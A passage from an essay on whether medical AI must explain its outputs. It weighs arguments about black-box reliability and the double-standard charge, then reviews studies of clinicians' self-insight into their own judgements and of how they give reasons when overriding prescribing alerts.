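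Like Rudin, Babic and colleagues distrust a second model that explains the first, but Rudin would replace the black box and they would usually keep it and test it. They compare the black box to a prescription drug. Many physicians reasonably trust a drug whose trials they know little about, because a regulator approved it and other experts use it. But this trust may be premature for software. According to Babic and colleagues, most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires a company to show, usually without a clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A hospital that gives up explanations may therefore not get tested accuracy in return.

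They would also let doctors change the inputs and see how the result changes, which is close to what Holzinger asks for. They make an exception for decisions that allocate scarce resources. If software used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people should be able to know the rules in advance. It is hard to say how far this exception extends. An alert that sends one patient to the last intensive care bed also allocates a scarce resource, although its designers may think of it as a diagnostic tool.

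### Reliability as a reason for belief

A doctor who accepts an answer she can't check needs some justification for believing it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose a theory called computational reliabilism, under which she may believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. The medical staff can't follow the calculation, but they may trust the dose because the program is reliable. The theory compares a reliable program with one that has merely been lucky so far:

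$$P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{reliable}) > P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{right so far by luck})$$

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result depends on the essential features of the model or on some poor simplification in it
- the record of successes and failures in designing and running such programs
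- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't replace evidence of a program's reliability. Engineers explain a program by building a second one, and then need a reason to trust the second. This argument applies to post-hoc explanations but not to a risk score with a few printed weights, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on such simple models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but Rudin disputes this. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent, because they say their theory doesn't require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

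A program can be reliable for one group of patients and unreliable for another. Suppose the pneumonia system is right for 95% of all emergency patients, but the test data include only 20 people over 75 with a previous heart attack, and it was right for 14 of them. Its true accuracy for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The more closely a group resembles the doctor's patient, the fewer past cases it contains, so a track record is least informative about the group that matters most to her decision. Reliability can also differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes the practical view that opacity matters if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that clinicians and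 machines decide well together.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They agree about the prediction, and both would say they are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument convincing but still see reasons for fear. The first is that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

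### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who demand to see inside a machine hold it to a higher standard than they hold other people. For example, someone who stays in on Saturday night might explain that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, and nobody asks her about the state of her neurons. Judges give similar reasons, which may conceal motives they are barely aware of. Zerilli and colleagues take most of their examples from courts and public administration, but experiments can test whether clinicians know their own reasoning any better.

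They support a legal right to explanations, but they think a machine's explanation need only match the ones people give, for example by listing the factors that counted most or saying what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They criticise a committee of the British House of Lords that wanted to delay any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life until it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They think no human decision-maker could meet that standard.

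Zerilli and colleagues argue that oversight should depend on how much is at stake. For high-stakes work such as medical screening, they want both people and machines to be certified and to have their performance checked regularly. They make an exception for software that could become far more accurate and less biased than people, which regulators might reasonably hold to a stricter standard. This exception could apply widely, because they also ask why anyone would adopt software that was no better than a person.

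### Replies and counter-replies

A hospital can question a doctor about a bad decision, retrain her, and dismiss her if necessary. Zerilli and colleagues argue that software doesn't need penalties because it has none of the motives that lead people astray. Compulsory updates could replace retraining. They also doubt that questioning achieves much. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

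This answer overlooks that people can become committed to the reasons they give. If a doctor says she withheld fluid because of a patient's swollen ankles, her colleagues will object when she ignores swollen ankles tomorrow. In some experiments, psychologists secretly altered people's ratings of political statements, and many participants then defended opinions they had never expressed. Their views often remained shifted towards the altered ratings a week later, especially if they had given reasons. Their explanations were false at first but matched their later views better. A post-hoc explanation of a network doesn't change the network in this way. However, the psychologists weren't studying clinicians, and a doctor who commits herself to a bad reason may be worse off than one who gave none.

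Another reply is that a faulty program can repeat the same error on a huge number of patients. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's ruling also affects everyone in a similar position, and that a wider effect simply raises the stakes. But they don't consider how shared errors weaken second opinions. If two doctors each miss 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If two hospitals use the same program and it misses 10%, running it again at the second hospital won't catch any of them. However, a repeated error is easier to detect in the statistics, and engineers can correct it everywhere at once. The difference justifies closer monitoring of software, but it justifies explanations only if they expose errors that monitoring would miss.

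Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, makes a different objection to the argument. Even if machines are as transparent as people, the hidden part of human thinking is familiar, fairly uniform and slow to change, whereas the hidden part of an AI system varies with its data, design and goals. Hill's main example, a machine that destroys humanity to make paper clips, is remote from reading X-rays, but the point is more persuasive on a small scale. If a colleague says "look at her ankles", the doctor can fill in the rest, because both learned how a failing heart causes swelling and both know roughly what the other would never overlook. She can't assume any of this about a program that gives the same reason. Still, Hill offers no measurements of how uniform human judgement is, and doctors who see the same patient often disagree.

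People's inability to explain their decisions fully may also be a fault that medicine should repair. If machines can explain themselves and people can't, consistency is a poor reason to ask less of the machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that engineers can often inspect and change a program in ways that nobody can inspect or change a brain, and that this control makes people more responsible for what the program does. They discuss the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A sensor gave a false reading, and the plane's software pushed the nose down. Investigators had to examine the design to learn that the designers had made the software rely heavily on one sensor. An everyday explanation, such as that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, would leave this out.

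The crash is a good reason to keep records of a system's design and inputs. It is a weaker reason to require explanations of a neural network's output, because the network's designers never chose its individual weights.

More recently, some writers have returned to defending explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to London that preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice. A patient benefits only if her doctor interprets and uses the output well, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could produce better results. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some criticisms of current explanation methods but think that clinical testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more modestly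 that even an approximate explanation can help a clinician predict how a system will behave, make the clinician and system more accurate together, and help her justify what she does. Blackman and colleagues (2025) review the debate and find a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### What this means for overruling

If accuracy is what matters, London's argument also applies to a doctor's judgement when she overrules a system. London thinks the reliability of software is easier to measure and improve than that of the "neural network in the clinician's head". A hospital that agreed would record what happened to patients after each disagreement to find out where its doctors' vetoes help and where they do harm, rather than accept seniority or a strong feeling as enough to justify a veto.

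A veto may still be justified without a track record. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluid to a patient with a dialysis catheter, could hardly have had statistics on his previous refusals. He relied on a well-established fact about failing kidneys. London's argument applies only where causal knowledge is poor, so it doesn't rule out a veto like this one.

A doctor can also reject a recommendation while accepting the prediction behind it. Suppose a treatment does an amount of good $B$ if the patient has the disease and an amount of harm $H$ if she doesn't, and the probability of disease is $p$. The treatment is worth giving if $pB > (1-p)H$, which is the same as

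$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If antibiotics help a patient with pneumonia four times as much as they harm one without it, the doctor should give them whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 20%. If extra fluid harms a patient with heart failure five times as much as it helps one with pneumonia, she should give it only when that probability is above 83%. With these invented figures, she could accept the machine's 81%, start the antibiotics and withhold the fluid. Tests of the system's accuracy help to establish how far she can trust $p$, but they don't determine $B$ and $H$, which depend partly on what the patient cares about.

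### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about matters that researchers could investigate, though evidence on one of them often can't settle another. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* makes this point about accuracy, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients, each of which needs its own test. The two sides give different answers, or assume them, to these questions:

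- How much accuracy does an interpretable model lose? Babic and colleagues concede that it may lose little on structured patient records, and expect larger losses on images and genetic data.
- Does accuracy in a trial carry over to other hospitals and unusual patients, and how quickly would monitoring detect a failure? The case for tested accuracy is weak if the answers are "often not" and "slowly".
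- How often does a post-hoc explanation correctly report what produced the output?
- Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice? To find out, researchers would have to show clinicians the same predictions with and without explanations.
- How well do clinicians know what drove their own decisions, and does questioning them bring it out? The charge of a double standard depends on this.
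- When clinicians overrule a well-tested system, how often are they right, and can anyone tell in advance which vetoes will be the good ones?

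## Can clinicians explain their own judgements?

Holzinger and colleagues questioned a pathologist in 2019 about his diagnosis of alcoholic liver disease, and he gave what most people would accept as a full explanation. Some of his twelve observations were signs of damage, such as fat in about 30% of the working tissue and white blood cells around most of the swollen liver cells. Others were normal findings. For example, the lobules, the small units that make up the liver, had kept their structure, which counts against cirrhosis. He also described his general procedure, which runs from the size of the specimen down to the nuclei of single cells and covers several dozen features.

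A colleague with the slide and a microscope could check all of this. But she couldn't tell how much the swollen cells had mattered compared with the fat, or whether he would have made the same diagnosis without the scarring. He didn't say how much weight he gave each finding, and he may not have known. One diagnosis can't show how he weighted them, because many ways of combining twelve findings would lead to the same answer. To find out which one a clinician uses, researchers have to watch that clinician judge many cases.

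### How judgement analysis works

Judgement analysis starts from what clinicians decide, and only later asks what they say about it. The researcher chooses some findings that might matter, called cues, and writes descriptions of several dozen patients in which the cues vary. A doctor rates every patient, for instance by how likely pneumonia is on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher then uses regression to find the weights that best predict her ratings:

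$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the cues and $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted rating. The equation works much like a risk score, except that it predicts the doctor's rating instead of the disease. The weights are her tacit policy. Afterwards the researcher asks how much each cue influenced her, often by having her divide 100 points among the cues. Her answer is her stated policy, and the agreement between the two policies is her self-insight.

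Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case rates eight invented patients:

| Patient | Shadow on X-ray | Fever | Swollen ankles | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 30 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 45 |
| 3 | yes | no | no | 75 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 80 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 30 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | 35 |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | 65 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 80 |

Every combination of findings occurs once, so the weights are simply differences between averages. The four patients with a shadow average 75 and the four without one average 35, so a shadow adds 40 points. By the same method, fever adds 10 and swollen ankles subtract 5:

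$$\hat{Y} = 32.5 + 40(\text{shadow}) + 10(\text{fever}) - 5(\text{ankles})$$

Each prediction is 2.5 points away from her actual rating. The usual measure of fit is the share of the variance in her ratings that the equation explains, where $\bar{Y}$ is her average rating of 55:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (Y - \hat{Y})^2}{\sum (Y - \bar{Y})^2} = 1 - \frac{50}{3500} \approx 0.99$$

Suppose she says she gave 40 of her 100 points to the shadow, 30 to the fever and 30 to the ankles. In her tacit policy the shares are about 73, 18 and 9. Ratings calculated from her stated weights would explain 71% of the variance in her actual ratings. Equal weights would explain 58%, and anyone who knew whether each finding should raise or lower the rating could have used equal weights without meeting her. So she knows something about her own policy, but she greatly overestimates how much the ankles affect her ratings.

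Cues come in different units, such as years and degrees, so researchers usually standardise the weights. A standardised weight is how many standard deviations the rating changes when the cue changes by one standard deviation.

The equation doesn't describe her thoughts, and she may never have added anything up. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) treats such equations as models of a doctor who thinks "as if" she were following them. The tacit policy is therefore also a post-hoc explanation, and it could in principle have the fault that Rudin found in ProPublica's model of COMPAS, which matched the program's scores but may have given the wrong reason for them. Judgement analysts can guard against this fault because, unlike ProPublica, they write the cases themselves and can vary fever independently of everything else on the page. A consistent difference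 in ratings between patients with and without fever must then be due to the fever.

### Rheumatologists and family doctors

Kirwan and colleagues describe a 1983 study of two rheumatologists who worked in the same department and looked after the same patients. Each judged the severity of rheumatoid arthritis in 50 "paper patients", or written cases, from five measures: tender joints, everyday functioning, pain, morning stiffness and the patient's own overall assessment. The two doctors had quite similar beliefs about how they made these judgements, but in their ratings one relied heavily on the patient's own assessment and the other ignored it. They might not have discovered this difference by discussing their methods.

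In 1986 Kirwan's group published a larger test, in which 89 rheumatologists judged 50 paper patients on ten measures and divided 100 points among the measures to show how much weight they gave each. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a doctoral thesis on family doctors, compares the results with those of similar studies. Regression equations explained 73% of the variance in the rheumatologists' judgements. On average, the weights they stated explained 39%, slightly less than the 41% explained by weighting all ten measures equally. For 49 of the 89, the stated weights predicted their judgements less well than equal weights did.

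The 73% somewhat overstates how well the regression captures the doctors' judgements. An equation with ten adjustable weights can fit some of the chance variation in 50 ratings, and the standard correction would reduce 73% to about 66%. Equal weights are not fitted to the ratings, yet they did as well as the doctors' own accounts. Kirwan's group also interviewed a few doctors, who could describe their rules in as much detail as they liked. These rules explained 34% of the variance, against 88% for equations the researchers derived from one set of patients and tested on another.

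Another possible excuse is that doctors are inconsistent, since nobody can accurately report a policy she doesn't stick to. Kirwan and Currey, in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart. When a case appeared twice in one sitting, the two ratings correlated at 0.76. Any account of their policies could therefore explain at most roughly 76% of the variance in their ratings, because the rest is noise. If the limit was similar for the rheumatologists in the 1986 study, which it may not have been, their stated policies explained about half of the variance that could be explained. Ratings made a year apart correlated at 0.70, so the doctors in Kirwan and Currey's study did have stable policies.

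Rheumatologists still rely on such judgements even though they have standard scores for the disease. *The prevalence and types of discordance between physician perception and objective data*, an American study from 2019, found that over half of the rheumatologists surveyed used their own perception to decide whether a patient was in remission.

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, turned to family doctors and a harder decision. In 1993 they recruited 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth, in south-west England, about a quarter of those they had written to. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol on a computer screen. The screen listed 13 cues, and the doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards an interviewer went through the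 cues and asked how much each had influenced the doctor's decisions, from 0 to 10. The researchers obtained usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviews from 34. For six of the cues they found:

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe | Doctors whose ratings it significantly raised | Median stated weight (out of 10) | Average tacit weight (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
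| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

When asked, doctors gave diabetes and family history the same median weight, but diabetes affected their decisions more than twice as much as family history did. They were usually right when they said they had not used a cue, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors matter medically but couldn't weigh so many at once by intuition.

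"Had not used" is slightly too strong. With 130 cases, if an equation explains half of the variance in a doctor's ratings, a weight has to reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant, so a doctor who gave family history a small but real weight of 0.10 would appear in the table to have ignored it. The average weights avoid this problem and still show that the doctors greatly overestimated how much weight they gave family history.

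The doctors' most revealing comments were about smoking. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which could strengthen the case for treatment, and 11 doctors said that it did. But 19 said they would be less likely to prescribe to a smoker, and the ratings of 11 showed this clearly. Some thought the drug would be wasted because smoking was the bigger danger, and some wanted to withhold it until the patient stopped smoking. Others made a moral argument, which Evans and colleagues summarise as "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" Doctors who marked smokers down also tended to mark down overweight patients (a modest correlation of 0.33).

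Doctors may know their policies but find it hard to turn them into numbers, in which case they might recognise a policy that they could not describe. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) tested this by asking 32 British family doctors to pick out their own policy from a set that included those of their peers. They were no better at picking out the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had calculated from their decisions.

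In the same article, 30 family doctors made prescribing decisions with the information hidden, choosing which items to reveal for each patient. The items they chose resembled their stated policies but not the weights calculated from their decisions. These doctors seem to have known what they paid attention to and assumed that it influenced their decisions. For example, a doctor who always asks about family history will remember asking, even if the answer rarely changes what she prescribes.

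### Why people misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people can't directly observe the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by inferring a plausible cause, much as a bystander would.

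This fits the family doctors quite well. They had all learned that a family history of heart disease is dangerous, so it was a plausible reason for prescribing. The same explanation also covers why doctors in several studies that Harries reviews agreed with each other more in their stated policies than in their tacit ones. They had read similar textbooks but acquired their habits separately.

The shoppers missed something that had influenced them, whereas the Plymouth doctors mainly claimed influences that had been weak or absent. That is somewhat reassuring, because a hidden influence is more worrying than an exaggerated one. But the interviewer had read out all 13 cues, which made it hard for the doctors to leave any out, and regression can only detect the effects of factors the researchers chose to vary. If the doctors prescribed less towards the end of the list because they were tired,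 or would have treated a patient with a foreign name differently, neither the interview nor the regression would have shown it.

Harries also discusses critics who think that Nisbett and Wilson proved less than they claimed. Someone can correctly state the rule she tries to follow without knowing how strongly each input correlates with her answers, just as a programmer can know a program's code without having seen a table of its results. People are also poor at estimating correlations in general. Without prior expectations about the data, they fail to notice correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, and describe ones of 0.6 and 0.8 as small. A doctor who misjudges how much weight she gives each input may therefore be bad at statistics rather than especially unaware of her own thinking.

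A different explanation is that some skills can't be put into words at all. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who had trained as a doctor, called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first he sees only ribs, the heart and some blotches, and suspects that the experts are making up the rest. After some weeks of looking at X-rays and listening to his teacher, he begins to see the lungs and the signs of disease, which he couldn't have learned to do from the teacher's words alone.

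Psychologists who study experts have reached a similar view by experiment. After a brief look, chess masters can rebuild a position of 20 to 25 pieces from a real game because they recognise familiar groups of pieces. With an impossible arrangement, they place only about six, no better than beginners. Experienced doctors often seem to recognise illnesses in this way, and Harries cites evidence that a few striking features can be enough to prompt a diagnosis. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people report their thoughts, pointed out that recognition has no intermediate steps. Someone who recognises a face can therefore report only the result, whereas someone doing long division can report each step.

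Radiologists provide the clearest medical example. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, for a fifth of a second each, which is too short for the eyes to move around the image. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. In 2013 the psychologist Karla Evans and others found that radiologists who saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, but were bad at locating the abnormality. The same group later found that radiologists did better than chance even when they glimpsed only the breast without the cancer. A radiologist asked to justify that judgement would have no lump to point to, and any specific reason she gave would be a guess.

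These experiments show that radiologists can detect an abnormality before they can explain what they saw, but not that they usually work this way. In practice, a radiologist searches the film after her first impression and can describe what she finds. Kundel and Nodine's figures suggest that this search catches many abnormalities that a glance misses. The pathologist's twelve observations probably combined the two processes, since he may have recognised the disease almost at once and then gone through his checklist. He could have described the checklist accurately without explaining much about how he recognised the disease.

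### How much the evidence can bear

Paper patients, or written cases, make judgement analysis possible, but doctors may judge them differently from real patients. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I. Rheumatologists' opinions*, by Kirwan's group, reports a very high correlation (0.90) between rheumatologists' judgements of real patients and their judgements of the same patients on paper. Rheumatologists, however, already work largely from measurements that are easy to write down. To diagnose an ear infection, a doctor has to look at the eardrum. Harries describes a comparison in which diagnoses of ear infections from real patients, written cases and written cases with a photograph agreed only moderately (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). General practitioners told researchers that these paper patients were not very lifelike.

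Written cases also leave out part of the pathologist's task. If a case lists "swollen liver cells", he doesn't have to recognise them himself. Judgement analysis based on such cases can test how he combines findings but not how he recognises them, which may be harder to explain.

Using independent cues causes a subtler problem. In real patients, findings occur together. Someone with diabetes is more likely to be overweight and to have high blood pressure, so a doctor who notices one of these has partly taken account of the others. Researchers remove these correlations to separate the weights, and a doctor who sensibly relies on one cue can then appear to neglect the others. Harries reports that students who judged possible room-mates showed better self-insight when the cues were correlated as they are in life. The correlation between stated and tacit weights rose from about 0.41 to 0.58 with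 six cues, and from about 0.60 to 0.73 with twelve. The Plymouth doctors might have shown better self-insight with more natural cases, but the researchers would then have found it harder to separate the effects of the cues.

It might also seem naive to represent a doctor by a sum of weighted findings. She might use a rule such as "treat if the cholesterol is very high, but otherwise only if there is diabetes". The psychologists who developed judgement analysis have a formula that helps to show how much a sum leaves out, called the lens model equation:

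$$r_a = G R_s R_e + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

The doctor's accuracy, $r_a$, is the correlation between her judgements and the truth. $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues fits her judgements, and $R_e$ measures how well a second weighted sum of the same cues predicts the truth. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between what the first sum misses in her judgements and what the second misses in the truth. If the first sum replaced the doctor, its accuracy would be $GR_e$. If $C$ is zero, her own accuracy is $GR_eR_s$. Because $R_s$ is below 1, the sum is then more accurate than she is, simply because it is consistent. If $C$ is large, she has noticed something real that the sum misses.

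*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies from medicine, business, education and psychology and found that the equations were more accurate than the people overall. The medical results were less one-sided, with the equation doing better in eight of thirteen comparisons with physicians and clinical psychologists and worse in five. It did worst against clinical experts who estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, where it trailed by up to 0.17. In a task like that, a clinician who describes a complicated rule may be describing it accurately and still score low on self-insight. Harries tested this possibility with family doctors and rejected it, because linear modelling did not account for the pattern of their errors. In other studies that let people state more complicated rules, the rules also usually fitted worse than a simple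 regression.

A more basic limitation is that a tacit policy averages over many patients, while a demand to retrace a decision concerns one. A doctor who usually gives ankles little weight may have been strongly influenced by them in a particular case. Asking her to think aloud as she decides could help show this, but the method works less well with doctors than one might hope. Ericsson and Simon thought that it could reliably show what someone is attending to from moment to moment, before she forgets it or tidies it up. In one study that Harries cites, however, doctors thought aloud about whether to prescribe a steroid, and the transcripts ranged from a single sentence to three pages. Thinking aloud also records what doctors attend to, which the experiment with hidden information suggests is a poor guide to what influences them.

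Having to explain a judgement can even change it. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams. Those students' ratings were further from experts' ratings than those of students who only tasted and scored the jams. Doctors may react differently, since they have far more practice at giving reasons for diagnoses than students have at giving reasons for liking a jam. But a rule that made clinicians justify every judgement might affect what they decide as well as what they record.

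Some studies have found much better self-insight. In one from 1975, university staff and graduate students judged applications for financial aid from three cues. Their stated weights explained 75% of the variance in their judgements, nearly as much as the 79% explained by regression. With seven cues and a different decision, the figures were 58% and 73%. Harries notes that clinicians usually do worse than other groups, but that apparent self-insight also depends on the task. People tend to spread their stated weights fairly evenly, so they appear to have more self-insight when they use all the cues than when they rely on only one or two.

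A clinician's account of their own judgement can be nearly right and still mislead colleagues. Kirwan and colleagues describe two general practitioners who diagnosed ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The first reported looking for a red eardrum, or one that was dull, pink and painful, but relied on redness alone. The second reported looking for a red or pink eardrum, or one with visible blood vessels that was also bulging, but diagnosed an infection even without the bulging. Their accounts fitted 87% and 84% of their decisions, respectively. Their stated rules would have led them to agree on 80% of cases, but the rules they actually used would have led them to agree on 58%.

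The tests of self-insight described here date from 1975 to 2000, and most of the doctors were British. More recent work at least confirms that doctors' tacit policies differ widely. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, sent 28 Irish general practitioners 34 descriptions of a 45-year-old man with chronic back pain, varying only five cues: mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. In judging how severe the case was, one doctor put 90% of the weight on mobility and another put 98% on pain. No doctor gave motivation the most weight for severity, but 39% did when they predicted future disability from the same cues. If the doctor who relied on mobility and the one who relied on pain disagreed about a patient, neither would be likely to guess why unless both could describe their own weights accurately.

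### Wrong weights and sound reasons

A doctor who is wrong about what influenced her can still be right about the patient. Family history is a good reason to consider treating raised cholesterol, whether or not it affected what the Plymouth doctors did. To assess a justification, a colleague has to ask whether the finding is present, whether it bears on the disease, and whether it outweighs the evidence against the decision. The colleague can answer these questions even if the doctor has poor self-insight, because they are about the patient and the disease. But poor self-insight does make the doctor unreliable about what would have changed her decision.

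The regression gave smoking an average weight of −0.09, but that figure can't distinguish a doctor who thinks the drug would be wasted on a smoker from one who thinks a smoker doesn't deserve it. A medical colleague could challenge the first doctor with evidence about smokers who take the drug, and an ethics committee could tell the second to stop withholding it for that reason. Both responses depend on the doctor's own account of their reasons. Although the doctors' statements contained errors, the researchers learned something from them that no equation could have recovered. It helped that the doctors spoke frankly, which they might not have done to an employer.

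Where weights do matter, doctors' accounts of them are unreliable. If a hospital built software from its specialists' stated rules, the program would make different decisions from the specialists. Two doctors who compared their methods might wrongly conclude that they agreed. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a machine may also believe that her estimate already allows for the swollen ankles when they barely changed it. In that case, she would do better to consider the ankles again as separate evidence than to trust her feeling that she has taken them into account.

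The studies suggest that doctors mostly can't list the exact weight of every finding, so the charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who wants a machine to do so because they believe doctors can. The charge is less persuasive against someone who wants reasons that a second person can check. The pathologist gave such reasons without listing any weights, because anyone who doubted the swollen cells could look at the slide. A machine could do the same by naming a finding that is present and relevant to the diagnosis. As with the pathologist, this would not show that the finding had produced the answer.

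## Why clinicians may be unwilling to explain

The doctors in the self-insight studies were trying to explain themselves, but Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2017 that experts are sometimes not even willing to explain a decision.

A doctor may leave a decision unexplained because she can't explain it, has no time, prefers not to, or was never asked. The record looks the same in every case, but if a hospital starts requiring reasons, what it gets will depend greatly on why they were missing. A doctor who was simply never asked will probably give good reasons. One who doesn't know what influenced her will guess, one who is in a hurry will enter whatever is quickest to type, and one who finds the true reason embarrassing will substitute a more respectable one.

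There is much less direct evidence about doctors who prefer not to explain than about doctors who can't. A doctor who hides a reason from her colleagues may well hide it from researchers too.

*Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* (Brown, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the causes. The researchers read the records behind 2,298 antibiotic prescriptions from a health system near Chicago that had no associated clinic visit or coded infection. In 92% of cases someone had written down a reason in ordinary prose, which a search for codes would miss. The researchers asked the prescribers about 160 of the rest and got answers about 62. In 19% of the answers the patient was travelling, and in 18% the clinician had made a diagnosis but not recorded it. In another 19% the antibiotic was for the prescriber's own family, which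 professional guidance strongly discourages. Those prescribers knew their reason and had some motive for leaving it out, though they may just have been informal about treating family. Nobody explained the other 98, and Brown and colleagues suspect that some of those reasons were worse. Even so, reluctance can account for only a small share of the reasons that seemed to be missing.

### When the computer asks for a reason

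Clinicians most often have to account for their decisions when they prescribe. If a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, the hospital's software shows a warning and usually prompts her for a reason if she overrides it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million such alerts from ten American sites in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them. They always gave a reason at the two sites that required one, and at the other eight they gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides, depending on the site.

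The ten menus contained 177 different reasons, but three stock categories covered 78% of the overrides that came with a reason: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. In 84,911 cases the clinician picked a reason unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", because many sites used one list for every kind of alert. One site's list had 100 items. Wright and colleagues warn that some users probably choose the top item, or any item, to get on with the order.

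When a doctor overrides an alert and gives "will monitor" as the reason, researchers can check whether the monitoring happened. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often in a group of Boston-area practices. The reviewers judged 338 of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed monitoring in only 43. Some prescribers may have intended to monitor and forgotten. Prescribers who chose "other" were supposed to give details, and in 80 of 98 cases they didn't. But the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of those 80, so prescribers who gave no details were often not hiding anything unusual.

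A clinician can give a poor reason for a good decision. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers who looked at these and other medication alerts considered about 60% of the overrides appropriate. They judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% when the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% when it did so because of the patient's kidneys. An auditor could therefore learn a great deal about whether overrides were appropriate from the type of alert, before reading the clinicians' reasons.

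At two hospitals in Riyadh, clinicians overrode 4.2 million alerts in 31 months and gave almost no usable explanation for doing so. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, report that the most common reason, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Clinicians selected no reason in another 38% of cases. A few typed their own, but 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Yet two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79% of them appropriate, so many clinicians were evidently right to override the alert even though they didn't explain why. The 79% isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides, because the reviewers deliberately included many of the rarer alerts.

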